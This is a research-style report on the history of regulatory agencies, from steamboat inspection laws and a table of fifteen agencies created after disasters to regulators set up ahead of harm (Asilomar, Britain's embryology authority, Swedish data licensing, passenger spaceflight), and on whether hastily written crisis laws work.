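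The 1838 law created no agency. Owners had to have their boats inspected once a year and their boilers every six months. Federal district judges chose the inspectors, and the owner paid the inspector five dollars for the hull and five for the boilers. Nobody supervised the inspectors or had authority to define what counted as safe. The law otherwise relied on the courts. An explosion was in itself evidence of negligence, and a captain or engineer whose carelessness killed someone could face a manslaughter charge.

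In 1848 Edmund Burke, the federal Commissioner of Patents, reported on how this had worked. Judges often lived far from the ports and knew little about the people who applied to be inspectors. Captains could choose the most lenient inspector on their route, and inspectors who competed for fees had a reason to be lenient. Juries would not convict a careless engineer of manslaughter. In ten years the government had won nine convictions in eighteen prosecutions, and six of those convicted later escaped all or part of their penalties. One clause had made boats less safe by requiring owners to replace the hemp rope in the steering gear with iron rods or chains. Congress had to withdraw that requirement in 1843 because the boats had become hard to steer.

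### The Henry Clay and the law of 1852

Proposals to strengthen the law began almost at once. In 1840 a Senate committee recommended compulsory inspection by "competent and sworn officers", along with many of the technical rules that Congress adopted in 1852. Later bills include *A Bill To amend an act*, from January 1844, and *A Bill Supplementary to an act, approved July seventh*, which the House Committee on Commerce reported in February 1848. Steamboat engineers in Cincinnati asked for a licensing system in 1844. Meanwhile boats kept exploding, and Voulgaris counts more than 700 deaths in steamboat disasters between 1847 and 1852.

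On July 28, 1852, the steamboat Henry Clay caught fire on the Hudson River while racing another boat. It had about 500 passengers and two lifeboats, and at least 70 people died. The House passed a new steamboat bill 147 to 27 on August 25, according to Voteview's *32nd Congress > House > Vote 303*, and it became law 33 days after the fire, on August 30.

Congress can hardly have written the law in those 33 days. It had 43 sections, and much of its technical content dated back to the committee report of 1840. A draft was probably in circulation before the fire, though confirming this would require the date the bill was introduced. The fire may have hurried the vote, but it is less likely to have shaped the contents of the law, which dealt mostly with boilers and the licensing of crews. The law did also require fire pumps, metal lifeboats and a gap of at least eighteen inches between hot engine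 parts and anything flammable.

Eastern owners mostly opposed new legislation, while Western owners wanted the government to pay for inspections. Owners also supported licences for engineers. Langlois and colleagues suggest that licensing may have shifted some of the cost of training from owners to the government and the engineers, which would fit Stigler's theory. The owners also persuaded Congress to drop the rule that treated every explosion as evidence of negligence.

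This time Congress created a regulator. The president appointed nine supervising inspectors, who each ran a district and together formed a board that could make rules. Under them, salaried local inspectors certified boats, tested boilers at one and a half times their working pressure, and licensed pilots and engineers. The local inspectors could also revoke a licence, but they had to give written reasons, and the licence holder could appeal to the supervising inspector. Mashaw thinks this was the first federal law to require written reasons for an administrative decision.

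The board met in October 1852, two months before the law took effect, and began issuing rules. In March 1853 the *Baltimore Sun* reported what it called the first disciplinary decision. Inspectors in Cincinnati had suspended the licences of pilots who, before a collision in fog, had not rung their bells and blown their whistles at least every two minutes. The founding date, the power date and the date of first use fell within about seven months. Drug regulators waited 32 years after the first law for the power to keep an unsafe new medicine off the market.

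Langlois and colleagues tested whether the laws had made boats safer. They used western river traffic to estimate explosions per mile travelled by passengers and crew from 1825 to 1860, controlling for the age of the fleet, crowding and the general trend. The 1838 law had no detectable effect. After the 1852 law, explosions fell from 7.9 per billion miles in 1852 to 2.2 in 1853. They found no significant drop when they moved the start of regulation back to 1848 or 1850, which suggests that the change came with the law.

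But boats had been getting safer for decades as builders improved their pumps and boilers. The same study projects that without the law, explosions would have fallen to 3.7 per billion miles by 1860. The actual rate was 2.2. On these figures, the law reduced explosions, but some of the improvement would have happened without it. The projection uses only 27 years of data and leaves out fires and collisions, so it cannot show whether the law would have saved the passengers of the Henry Clay.

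### The Sultana and the law of 1871

Under the 1852 law, no superior could overrule the supervising inspectors, and the Treasury secretary had little authority over them. In 1855 a special agent complained to the secretary, in a report that Voulgaris quotes, that a service with nine heads was as monstrous as one with none. The law also exempted ferries, tugs and freight boats, and the board had asked Congress in its first annual report to close this gap.

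On April 27, 1865, the Sultana exploded on the Mississippi near Memphis. It had permission to carry 376 passengers and was carrying more than 2,400, most of them Union soldiers returning from Confederate prison camps. By some estimates, 1,800 people died, which would make it the deadliest shipwreck in American history. The man who had patched its boiler at Vicksburg told the inquiry that the captain was in too much of a hurry to wait for proper repairs.

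Congress did not pass a new law until February 1871, almost six years after the Sultana wreck. The law put a supervising inspector general in charge of the nine districts, set up a central office in Washington and extended inspection to all steam-powered vessels except public ones. The wreck did expose lax enforcement, since the boat was over its passenger limit. But six years is a long delay for a response to public anger, although the law is often presented as an answer to the Sultana. Newspapers in April 1865 were full of Lincoln's assassination and the end of the Civil War, and most of the dead were soldiers in transit, whose families lived far from the river. The law's two main changes also matched complaints from the 1850s. The agency that Congress reorganised in 1871 had existed for nineteen years, so the worst wreck came well after regulation began.

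### Fifteen agencies

The table below dates each body by the law or order that created it, unless the text says otherwise, and gives the event or harm that people most often connect with it. Agencies that followed a disaster tend to be better known, so the proportions in the table are not a reliable estimate for regulators in general.

| Body | Created | Prior event or harm | Gap | Timing class |
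|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat inspectors (US) | 1852 | Henry Clay fire, 1852: at least 70 dead | 1 month | After a catastrophe at home |
| Bureau of Mines (US) | 1910 | Monongah mine explosion, 1907: 362 dead | 2½ years | After a catastrophe at home |
| Federal Reserve (US) | 1913 | Panic of 1907: bank runs, and shares down by almost half | 6 years | After a catastrophe at home |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (US) | 1934 | Crash of 1929: shares down almost 90% by 1932 | Almost 5 years | After a catastrophe at home |
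| Federal Aviation Agency (US) | 1958 | Grand Canyon collision, 1956: 128 dead | 2 years | After a catastrophe at home |
| Nuclear Installations Inspectorate (Britain) | 1959 | Windscale reactor fire, 1957: no immediate deaths | Almost 2 years | After lesser harm |
| Federal road safety agencies (US) | 1966 | Road crashes: about 50,000 deaths a year | No single event | After lesser harm |
| Environmental Protection Agency (US) | 1970 | Air and water pollution | No single event | After lesser harm |
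| Occupational Safety and Health Administration (US) | 1970 | Work accidents: about 14,000 deaths a year | No single event | After lesser harm |
| Chemical Safety Board (US) | 1990 | Bhopal gas leak, 1984: thousands dead | 6 years | After a catastrophe elsewhere |
| Transportation Security Administration (US) | 2001 | Attacks of September 11, 2001: almost 3,000 dead | 10 weeks | After a catastrophe at home |
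| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (US) | 2010 | Financial crisis of 2008: trillions of dollars lost | 2 years | After a catastrophe at home |
| Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (US, offshore drilling) | 2011 | Deepwater Horizon, 2010: 11 dead, tens of billions of dollars in damage | 17 months | After a catastrophe at home |
| Nuclear Regulation Authority (Japan) | 2012 | Fukushima, 2011: over 100,000 people evacuated | 18 months | After a catastrophe at home |
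| Building Safety Regulator (England) | 2022 | Grenfell Tower fire, 2017: 72 dead | 5 years | After a catastrophe at home |

Two of these bodies were not regulators when Congress created them. The Chemical Safety Board, which did not open until 1998, investigates accidents and makes recommendations but cannot issue rules or fines. The law that founded the Bureau of Mines denied its staff any authority to inspect or supervise mines. Congress gave federal inspectors the right to enter coal mines in 1941, but did not let them order miners out of dangerous ones until 1952, a few months after an explosion at West Frankfort, Illinois, killed 119 men. The Monongah explosion led to a research bureau within three years, but federal inspectors could not stop work until 45 years after it.

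Several agencies created after a catastrophe already had supporters before it. President Eisenhower appointed an adviser, Edward Curtis, to study the crowding of American airspace in February 1956, four months before two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon. Curtis recommended an independent aviation agency the next year. In April and May 1958, two airliners collided with military jets in separate accidents, killing about 60 people. Senator Mike Monroney introduced a bill for the agency the day after the second collision, and Eisenhower signed it in August. Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor at Harvard, proposed a safety commission for financial products in the summer of 2007, a year before Lehman Brothers failed. The Federal Reserve took longer to create because there was no agreed plan after the panic of 1907. Congress set up a commission to study banking in 1908, and its Republican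 chairman produced a plan, but the Democrats won the 1912 election and rewrote it.

In Japan and the Gulf of Mexico, governments replaced existing regulators after catastrophes. Before Fukushima, Japan's nuclear inspectors worked inside the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. Before Deepwater Horizon, the Minerals Management Service both collected the government's royalties from offshore oil and regulated rig safety. Both arrangements resembled the AEC's dual mandate. The new bodies took over most of their predecessors' powers and staff. They count as new agencies, but oil companies had needed federal permits to drill in the Gulf for decades before 2010.

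### The hardest to classify

Road safety fits the class "after lesser harm" only because the report's definition of a catastrophe requires an event. Cars were killing about 50,000 Americans a year by 1966, far more than any steamboat, but a few at a time. Figures in Langlois and colleagues show that deaths per hundred million vehicle miles fell from 18 in the mid-1920s to between five and six by 1967. Total deaths rose because people drove so much more. The politics changed in 1966. Ralph Nader had published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, an attack on car makers, a few months earlier. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him, and its president had to apologise at a Senate hearing in March. Congress passed the safety law that summer. The scandal over the company's treatment of its critic, rather than a new accident, opened the policy window.

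Several events could be proposed as the catastrophe behind the Environmental Protection Agency. An oil well blew out off Santa Barbara, California, in January 1969, and in June an oil slick on the Cuyahoga River in Cleveland caught fire. Neither killed anyone, and the river had burned before. In October 1948, smog trapped over the steel town of Donora, Pennsylvania, killed about 20 people and made thousands ill, which meets the threshold for a catastrophe if enough of the illnesses were serious. But Congress did little in the following years, and an agency founded 22 years later is not plausibly a reaction to that smog. Nixon's order mostly collected existing programmes on air, water, pesticides and radiation from other departments. The agency opened on December 2, 1970, and its strongest powers over air pollution came from a separate law that he signed on December 31.

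Workplace safety raises a similar problem. The Triangle shirtwaist factory fire in New York killed 146 workers in 1911, long before the federal agency was created in 1970. But "work" covers so much that some catastrophe will always have come first, and the broader an agency's field, the less its place in the table means. President Johnson sent Congress a workplace safety bill in January 1968, but it failed that year. In November an explosion killed 78 miners at Farmington, West Virginia, and Congress responded with a strict law for coal mines only. The wider law that created the agency took two more years and came out of ordinary bargaining between unions and business over whether the Labor Department or an independent board should set the rules.

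Britain's nuclear inspectorate is hard to classify for a different reason. In October 1957 a reactor at Windscale, which made plutonium for bombs, burned for days and spread radioactive iodine over the surrounding farms. The government banned the sale of milk from about 200 square miles. No one died at the time, but later studies estimated that the release may have caused a hundred or more cancers. On those figures Windscale was a catastrophe, but Members of Parliament could not have known this when they voted in 1959. The new law required licences for commercial nuclear power stations, which electricity companies were then building, and made the operators arrange insurance. It exempted the Atomic Energy Authority, the public body that ran Windscale. The fire probably made licensing easier to pass, but it is unlikely to have been the main reason for a law that did not cover the reactor that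 burned.

### Disasters that produced no new regulator

The clearest evidence that a terrible accident need not lead to a new agency also comes from steamboats. In June 1904 the excursion steamer General Slocum caught fire in New York's East River, and more than 1,000 people died, mostly women and children. The ship had passed a federal inspection a month earlier. President Theodore Roosevelt dismissed the inspectors responsible, and new rules followed on lifejackets, fire hoses and metal bulkheads (Voulgaris 2026, *Written in Blood*). In 1915 the Eastland rolled over beside its dock in Chicago and 812 people died. Members of Congress introduced a bill in response, but it took nearly twenty years to pass. An agency already existed both times, so the obvious remedies were to punish its staff and tighten its rules.

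In April 1947 a fire broke out on the Grandcamp, a French ship loading ammonium nitrate fertiliser at Texas City, Texas. The cargo exploded, set fire to chemical plants on the shore and led to a second ship's explosion the next day. About 580 people died. Congress created no chemical safety agency. The Coast Guard, which had permanently taken over the old steamboat inspectors' work the year before, already had authority over dangerous cargo, and nobody seems to have had a bill for a broader regulator ready. The federal government was also in an awkward position, because its own plants had made the fertiliser for shipment to Europe. The argument was about who should pay. The victims sued the government, the Supreme Court ruled against them in 1953, and Congress voted them compensation in 1955. Congress did create a Chemical Safety Board 43 years after Texas City, but by then the disaster people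 remembered was Bhopal.

Covid-19 killed more than a million Americans, more than all the other events in the table and this section combined. In December 2022 Congress set up a White House office to coordinate preparations for the next pandemic but gave it no regulatory power. Federal and state health agencies already existed, and many people had come to resent their orders. The Supreme Court ended a federal ban on evictions in 2021 and blocked a rule requiring vaccination or testing at large employers in 2022, and many state legislatures cut back the emergency powers of health officials. A pandemic also has no owner or factory for a new agency to inspect. If investigators had shown that the virus escaped from a laboratory, Congress would have had a specific activity to license, but American intelligence agencies could not agree on its origin.

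## Which regulators were created ahead of harm, and what made that possible?

In 1974 American biologists stopped some of their own experiments because they feared that a dangerous organism might escape from a laboratory, although nothing had yet gone wrong. Their pause led to a committee and a set of safety guidelines, but never to a regulatory agency. Sweden did create a regulator for computer records in 1973, and Britain created one for embryo research in 1990, although neither activity had hurt anyone.

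### The biologists' pause

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In the summer of 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford, told a course on animal viruses that she planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, contacted her supervisor, Paul Berg, and insisted that the experiment stop, because the bacteria might escape and spread a cancer-causing gene among people. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) recounts that Mertz dropped the project. Berg saw no real danger at first but later decided to hold off too.

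At a conference in 1973, the biochemist Herbert Boyer described a much easier way to combine DNA from any two organisms, and biologists there voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to examine the risks. In July 1974 a committee under Berg called for a voluntary pause on the experiments that worried it most. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a case study for an AI safety institute, reports that everyone observed the pause, although some scientists disagreed and nobody could enforce it.

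The pause lasted until February 1975, when scientists from around the world met at Asilomar in California to write safety rules. Riskier experiments would need stricter containment, and a few should not go ahead at all. On the last night a law professor, Roger Dworkin, explained who might be legally liable if the research hurt someone. This frightened many of his listeners and encouraged them to agree on recommendations the next day. The organisers had hoped to avoid a vote, but the participants insisted on one and approved the rules overwhelmingly. James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure who had signed the call for a pause, voted against them.

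Many of these scientists also wanted to avoid government regulation. Grace lists fear of outside regulation among the main reasons for the conference, and the scientists largely got their way. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, had set up an advisory committee on recombinant DNA in 1974, and in June 1976 it issued guidelines based on the Asilomar rules. The guidelines do not have the force of a regulation, but *Innovation in biosafety oversight* explains that an institution that takes federal money for such research must follow them in all its recombinant DNA work, including privately funded projects. NIH could enforce them only by withholding money, so it could not close a laboratory and had no power over a company that took no grants.

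Senators Edward Kennedy and Jacob Javits asked President Ford in 1976 to extend the guidelines to private firms, and members of Congress introduced several bills to regulate the research, but none passed. *Innovation in biosafety oversight* attributes this partly to the success of the guidelines. Berg said that people lost interest in a ban once they saw that the technology might make money.

Companies seem to have behaved well without a law requiring it. Grace found that they followed the guidelines more strictly than most universities did, because they had more money for safety and a lot to lose. Her evidence comes partly from the organisers of the Asilomar conference, who had reason to remember it as a success. Yi points out that researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, which was bound by the guidelines, broke them during the race to clone the insulin gene.

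The strongest legal measure in the United States came from a city council. Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on the day NIH published its guidelines, and two weeks later it banned all recombinant DNA experiments for six months and appointed nine citizens to study the risk, according to *A Controversy On Tape*. Britain went further in 1978, when it required laboratories, including those of private firms, to notify the authorities before starting recombinant DNA work. It needed only new regulations to do this, because it already had a general law on safety at work.

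*Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* describes how the NIH committee's work was winding down by 1982 because the research had proved generally safe. The dangers never appeared, so we don't know whether the guidelines would have contained a dangerous organism. Grace thinks they would have helped somewhat, though the weakened *E. coli* that scientists bred for safety turned out to be hardier than they had believed. The federal government got legal power over private laboratories that merely possessed dangerous germs only in 2001 and 2002, after someone had mailed anthrax to journalists and senators and killed five people.

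### Britain's embryology authority

Louise Brown was born in Oldham, England, in 1978, the first baby conceived through in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body. She was healthy, and the technique had injured nobody. But newspapers worried about where it would lead, and in 1982 the government announced a public inquiry. The philosopher Mary Warnock chaired it, and members of other professions outnumbered the doctors and scientists. Warnock argued that outside scrutiny would also help researchers by assuring the public "that no nameless horrors are going on in laboratories", as *The Emergence and Development of Bioethics in the UK* quotes her.

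The Warnock committee considered evidence from about 300 experts and expert organisations, and 695 letters and submissions from the public, according to *A 14-day limit for bioethics*. In July 1984 it recommended that Parliament allow research on embryos up to 14 days after fertilisation. It also wanted a licensing body that could make decisions as well as give advice (Cave, 2023, *The Warnock Report on Human Fertilisation and Embryology (1984)*).

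Parliament nearly banned human embryo research instead. Early in 1985 the MP Enoch Powell introduced a bill to ban it, which won its first main vote by 238 to 66 but ran out of time. *The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD* (Theodosiou and Johnson, 2011) draws on parliamentary debates and private papers to reconstruct the campaign that scientists began in response. That year, the Medical Research Council and the obstetricians' professional college set up a voluntary licensing body to show that researchers would accept supervision while Parliament decided.

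The campaigners also found an argument that divided their opponents. Embryo research might let doctors test an embryo for an inherited disease before placing it in the womb (the "PGD" in Theodosiou and Johnson's title). Powell abhorred embryo research but approved of such tests, and he demanded evidence that anyone was working on them. Hardly anyone had been, but work picked up in 1986. Robert Winston's team in London announced the first pregnancy following such a test five days before the House of Commons voted on embryo research in 1990.

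The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act, passed that November, made it a crime to create, keep or use an embryo outside the body without a licence from a new Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority. The most serious offences carry up to ten years in prison, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act (1990)*. The authority began licensing clinics in 1991, so its founding and power dates are less than a year apart. The authority belongs in the class "before any harm".

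Progress Educational Trust's *Is the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority fit for purpose* points out that the main official reason for regulation was the special status of the embryo, and that when the government reviewed the law it mentioned the protection of patients only "in addition". Many people thought that experiments on embryos were wrong in themselves, however safely scientists did them. The authority shows that a legislature can create a strong regulator without a disaster, but because Parliament was not trying to prevent an accident, it is weaker evidence that a legislature can foresee a disaster and act on the forecast.

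### Data protection in Hesse and Sweden

The West German state of Hesse passed the world's first data protection law in 1970. The state was building a network of computing centres for its administration, and critics feared that officials would combine their records on citizens and know far more than the state parliament. The law created a commissioner who could examine how public bodies handled data, hear complaints and report to parliament. The commissioner could not forbid anything, and the law did not cover private companies, so the office was not a regulatory agency in the sense used here.

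Sweden created one three years later. Its 1970 census set off a public argument about how much the government should store on computers, and an official committee already studying access to public records took up the question. The Data Act of 1973 required anyone keeping a computer register of named people, including companies and clubs as well as public authorities, to have a licence from a new Data Inspection Board. The board could attach conditions to a licence and inspect the register, and running one without a licence was punishable by a fine or prison. Registers ordered by the government or parliament needed no licence, though the board had a right to comment on them first.

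Computers had done no notable harm to anyone's privacy in Sweden by then. German occupiers had used the Dutch paper population register to find Jews in the Second World War, but the Swedish debate was mainly about computers. The board soon had thousands of licence applications, most for harmless lists, and in 1982 parliament limited full licences to the more sensitive registers.

### Inspecting other countries' reactors

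President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in a December 1953 speech, and the International Atomic Energy Agency opened in Vienna in 1957. The United States wanted to share civilian nuclear technology with friendly countries without helping them build bombs. The agency's statute tasks it with both spreading the peaceful use of atomic energy and making sure that any help it gives does not serve a military purpose.

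The International Atomic Energy Agency was created before any country had turned a civilian reactor programme into a bomb, which its inspectors were supposed to prevent. But like the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, it came after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Unlike a national regulator, it deals with governments, and it can inspect only where a government has agreed to let it.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons agreed to inspections of all their nuclear material. In practice, inspectors checked the material and sites that each government declared. Iraq was a member, and inspectors visited its main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha regularly in the 1980s. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the United Nations Security Council ordered it to open everything to inspectors. That June, inspectors photographed a convoy of trucks carrying large magnets for enriching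 uranium, while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq had run a secret weapons programme for years, partly at Tuwaitha itself.

Iraq had not built a bomb, but this near miss still led to stronger inspections. In 1992 the agency's board confirmed that inspectors could ask to visit undeclared sites. In 1997 it approved an optional additional agreement under which governments provide much more information, admit inspectors at short notice and let them test dust for traces of nuclear material. North Korea had already shown the limits of these powers in 1993, when it refused a special inspection and announced that it would leave the treaty.

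### Germs from the Moon

Before the first Moon landing, the US government took precautions against a danger that most scientists thought very unlikely. In 1964 advisers to the National Academy of Sciences warned that astronauts might bring back organisms to which life on Earth had no resistance. Two years later NASA and the federal departments responsible for public health, farming and wildlife formed the Interagency Committee on Back Contamination. It helped plan a laboratory in Houston where astronauts and moon rocks would stay in isolation.

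The committee was advisory, but NASA could not easily ignore its members because they had legal powers of their own. The Public Health Service could detain infectious travellers, and the Department of Agriculture could keep foreign soil out of the country. On July 16, 1969, the day Apollo 11 took off, NASA also issued a regulation that let it quarantine anyone exposed to extraterrestrial material, with a fine or prison for those who disobeyed.

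NASA quarantined the astronauts for 21 days after they left the Moon, but the system had a serious gap. Lifting the sealed capsule onto the recovery ship with the crew inside was risky in a rough sea, so a diver opened the hatch in the Pacific and handed in protective suits. Any lunar organism floating in the cabin could have escaped through the open hatch. The committee had accepted this risk to protect the crew. Tests found no life in the samples, and NASA ended the quarantine after Apollo 14 in 1971.

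### Passenger spaceflight: a law that waits for an accident

In 1984, the US Congress gave the Department of Transportation the power to license private rocket launches. These launches had hurt nobody, though one rocket had blown up on its pad in Texas three years earlier. The companies wanted the law because the firm behind the first successful private launch had needed permission from several agencies. The government had its own reason to want it, since international treaties make the United States liable for damage that its companies' rockets do abroad. The licensing office, now part of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), has protected people on the ground ever since.

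People on board have had much less protection. In 2004, when several companies were preparing to sell trips to the edge of space, Congress barred the FAA for eight years from regulating passenger safety. The exceptions, now in the U.S. Code's *License applications and requirements*, let the FAA restrict a design or operating practice only if it has already caused a serious or fatal injury on a licensed or permitted flight, or contributed to an unplanned event that posed a high risk of one. Companies must tell passengers in writing that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe.

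Representative James Oberstar of Minnesota wanted minimum safety rules "to protect people before they are dead" (SpaceDaily, *Analysis Congress Restricts Private Space*). Greason, an industry spokesman, replied that the field was too experimental for precise standards. He told UPI (2004) that the companies had stopped an earlier version of the bill by making "panic calls to senators." The House passed a compromise by 269 to 120.

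Oberstar introduced a bill to change the law the following year, but it failed. In his House statement, *Introducing a Bill to Enhance the Safety of Commercial Space Flight*, Oberstar (2005) said the law codified what aviation experts call the "Tombstone Mentality", the habit of waiting for deaths before acting. He pointed out that the FAA and its predecessors had regulated aircraft makers since the 1920s without preventing the development of the jet airliner. The companies had a reasonable case against early rules, since their customers were few, knew the risk and chose to take it, and such rules might have locked in poor designs.

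On October 31, 2014, Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo broke up over California on a test flight, killing the co-pilot and seriously injuring the pilot (NTSB, *In-Flight Breakup During Test Flight, Scaled Composites SpaceShipTwo*). The accident met the law's condition for the FAA to write rules. The FAA wrote none, and the accident investigators recommended none, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025). Within two weeks, Claims Journal (2014) quoted an industry figure who had heard no call for new regulations from lawmakers or the FAA. The co-pilot was a professional test pilot, and the public reaction might have been very different if he had been a paying passenger.

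Congress has postponed the end of the ban eight times. It now runs until January 1, 2028, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (2026), which lists arguments for and against another extension. The FAA said in 2023 that it and the industry were ready for a new system. In an independent assessment that Congress required and the FAA commissioned, the RAND Corporation, a research institute, recommended letting the ban expire. An industry committee replied in 2025 that it saw no urgent need to do so. The FAA had expected rules to take about five years to write, so passengers may have no safety rules for some time after 2028. If a serious accident comes first, Congress and the FAA may feel pressure to produce rules quickly.

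### Conditions that helped

These cases share several conditions that could explain why governments acted early. The table gives a rough judgment of which were present in each case.

| Case | State ownership or security interest | Developers wanted legitimacy | Moral unease | Experts warned together | Small field | Binding power ahead of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private reactors (US, 1954) | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
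| Nuclear inspections (international, 1957) | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Only where states agree |
| Lunar quarantine (US, 1969) | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Computer records (Sweden, 1973) | No | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Recombinant DNA (US, 1976) | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No, only over funding |
| Private launches, public on the ground (US, 1984) | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
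| Embryo research (Britain, 1990) | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Private launches, passengers (US, 2004) | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |

None of the conditions is present in every case where a government gained binding power early. Sweden had only one of them, which suggests that legislators can act with few of the conditions in place when a licence costs little and the people who need one have no organisation to oppose the requirement.

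The kind of harm seems to matter too. Sweden and Britain gave their regulators broad powers over private conduct to protect privacy and the dignity of the embryo, respectively, rather than to prevent mass deaths. When the biologists feared an epidemic, the United States only made safety rules a condition of federal funding. The clearest case of a legislature giving a regulator lasting power over private firms because of a possible physical disaster is the Atomic Energy Commission in 1954, when the government already owned all of the technology.

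**State ownership or a security interest** lets a government set terms for something it already controls, such as reactors or moon rocks. Governments can also regulate what they don't control, as with British fertility clinics and Swedish companies. A state that owns a dangerous activity may exempt itself from regulation, as Britain did for Windscale in 1959 and Sweden did for registers its own government had ordered.

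Developers who want legitimacy seem to matter most when they face something worse than regulation. British scientists accepted licensing backed by criminal law because Powell had nearly got their work banned. American rocket companies asked for a licensing office in 1984 because it let them deal with one agency instead of several. By 2004 the same industry expected to fly passengers with or without safety rules, so it fought the rules, which would only have added costs.

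**Moral unease** helped create a regulator in Britain, but it had nearly the opposite effect in the United States. Americans were at least as divided over embryo research, and in 1996 Congress barred federal money for research that destroys embryos. It never set up a licensing body, so private researchers needed no federal licence for work that would have been a crime in Britain without one. Opponents who believe that an activity is killing do not want a government office to approve it, and supporters who escape a ban have little reason to ask for a regulator.

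**Experts who warn together** can act quickly. Berg's committee stopped experiments around the world within a year of the first formal request for a study. But the experts were less interested in what came afterwards, and Congress could cite their guidelines as a reason not to pass a law. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* found only six roughly comparable cases of private actors restraining a technology on their own. It lists a visible risk, a small field, respected scientists and the threat of government action among the conditions that make such efforts more likely. Several of these would also make it easier to create a regulator, so a successful voluntary effort may remove the case for an agency. An expert warning can also lead to neither voluntary restraint nor a regulator. Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars* counts geoengineering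 (deliberate changes to the climate) as a second field with an Asilomar-like process, yet the United States has created no dedicated regulator for it.

A small industry is easy to license, and one with few firms has less lobbying power. But smallness can also work against regulation, as it has in passenger spaceflight. The industry committee had given the field's early stage of development as a reason to wait, and in May 2025 the Congressional Research Service counted only three American companies able to launch people into space. Sweden, by contrast, licensed thousands of registers. Grace reports that Martin Rees, the British astronomer, suspects that Asilomar succeeded partly because the field was small, and that competition and commercial pressure would make such a consensus harder to reach today. His doubt applies mainly to voluntary agreements, which can fail if one laboratory refuses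 to join, whereas a licensing law also binds people who disagree with it.

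## Do agencies created early work better than agencies created late?

The case for acting early depends on early regulators preventing more harm than late ones. Thalidomide is a rare test of this, because the drug reached countries with and without a strong regulator at about the same time. In Britain, which had no body like the FDA, it caused birth defects in about 2,000 babies, while the usual count for the United States is 17.

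But the FDA could block thalidomide only because of a power it got in 1938, after Elixir Sulfanilamide had killed more than a hundred people. An agency created too late to prevent one disaster may be in place before the next. The comparison is good evidence that a regulator should have binding power before a new hazard arrives, but weaker evidence that legislators can design that power well without having seen a disaster in the field.

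### Laws written in a hurry

The regulation scholars Christopher Carrigan and Cary Coglianese make a general case against late reform in "Oversight in Hindsight", a chapter in a 2012 book. *Assessing Regulations in the Wake of Disaster* (The Regulatory Review, 2013) summarises their argument that, after a disaster, politicians blame the regulator first and want to change the rules before anyone has the facts. Some revive pet projects that had no public support, and others push whatever their voters already favour. The new rules may even contribute to a later disaster.

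Carrigan and Coglianese add that a disaster does not prove that the regulator failed. If good rules cut the chance of a serious blowout to one in 10,000 per oil well, an industry that drills 1,000 wells a year would still have one about every ten years. Only a ban on drilling would remove the risk, but most people want the oil. In *Learning from Regulatory Disasters*, Black (2014) reserves the term "regulatory disaster" for cases where a fault in the regulation helped to cause the harm.

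Bennear (2017), in *Economic analysis, risk regulation, and the dynamics of policy regret*, describes how people ask after a crisis why nobody did more. For example, engineers had designed the levees of New Orleans for "standard" hurricanes, not the worst ones. That may have been a mistake, but we can't tell from the flood alone, because protection against the worst storm might have cost more than it was worth.

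This argument applies mainly where a regulator already exists. Without one, legislators cannot mistake bad luck for an agency's failure, though they may still overestimate the danger.

In *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law*, Yale law professor Roberta Romano argues that Congress passes major financial laws only in a crisis, when it knows least about what went wrong. It therefore adopts ready-made proposals, many of them meant for other problems. She considers flaws inevitable because markets keep changing, and says the American system of checks and balances makes the flaws hard to remove. She calls this pattern an "Iron Law" in the abstract of *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*.

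One of Romano's examples is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed accounting scandals at several large companies. It required independent audit committees and limited the other services that auditors could sell to their clients. Reformers had wanted these rules for years, but Romano found little research showing that they reduced audit failures. Her other main example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The Act is 848 pages long, compared with 37 for the Banking Act of 1933, and it required regulators to write 400 rules and 87 studies. By its first anniversary, regulators had missed 104 deadlines. The Act also did not reform Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored mortgage companies that Romano considers central to the crisis.

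Such mistakes can last. Congress took eight years to exempt even the smallest firms from one costly Sarbanes-Oxley audit requirement, and decades to repeal its 1933 separation of commercial and investment banking.

The same paper contains evidence that haste is not the main problem. The Basel accords are international rules on how much capital banks must hold. Central bankers and bank supervisors write them, with far more expertise than Congress and much less pressure from the press. They worked on the second accord from 1998 to 2004, and no crisis in their own countries' banks had prompted it. Yet Romano argues that the accords made the 2008 crisis worse by treating mortgages as safe, which encouraged banks everywhere to hold them. If experts with six years and no crisis at home can fail this badly, a law written before a disaster may be no better than one written after it.

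John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, argues in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012) that financial reform laws can pass only in a crisis. Investors are scattered and badly organised, while banks are few and rich. A crisis gives politicians a reason to organise the investors. Once it fades, the industry regains its influence, and weak enforcement and quiet amendments follow. Coffee calls this cycle the "Regulatory Sine Curve". On this view, a government that waits for better information loses its chance to pass a law.

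Romano proposes that Congress set an expiry date on each crisis law, so that it must review the law after five or six years. Many states tried such reviews on their agencies in the 1970s. The reviews closed no major agency, but studies found that they improved how some agencies worked. Coffee objects that the banks would be in control again by the time of a review.

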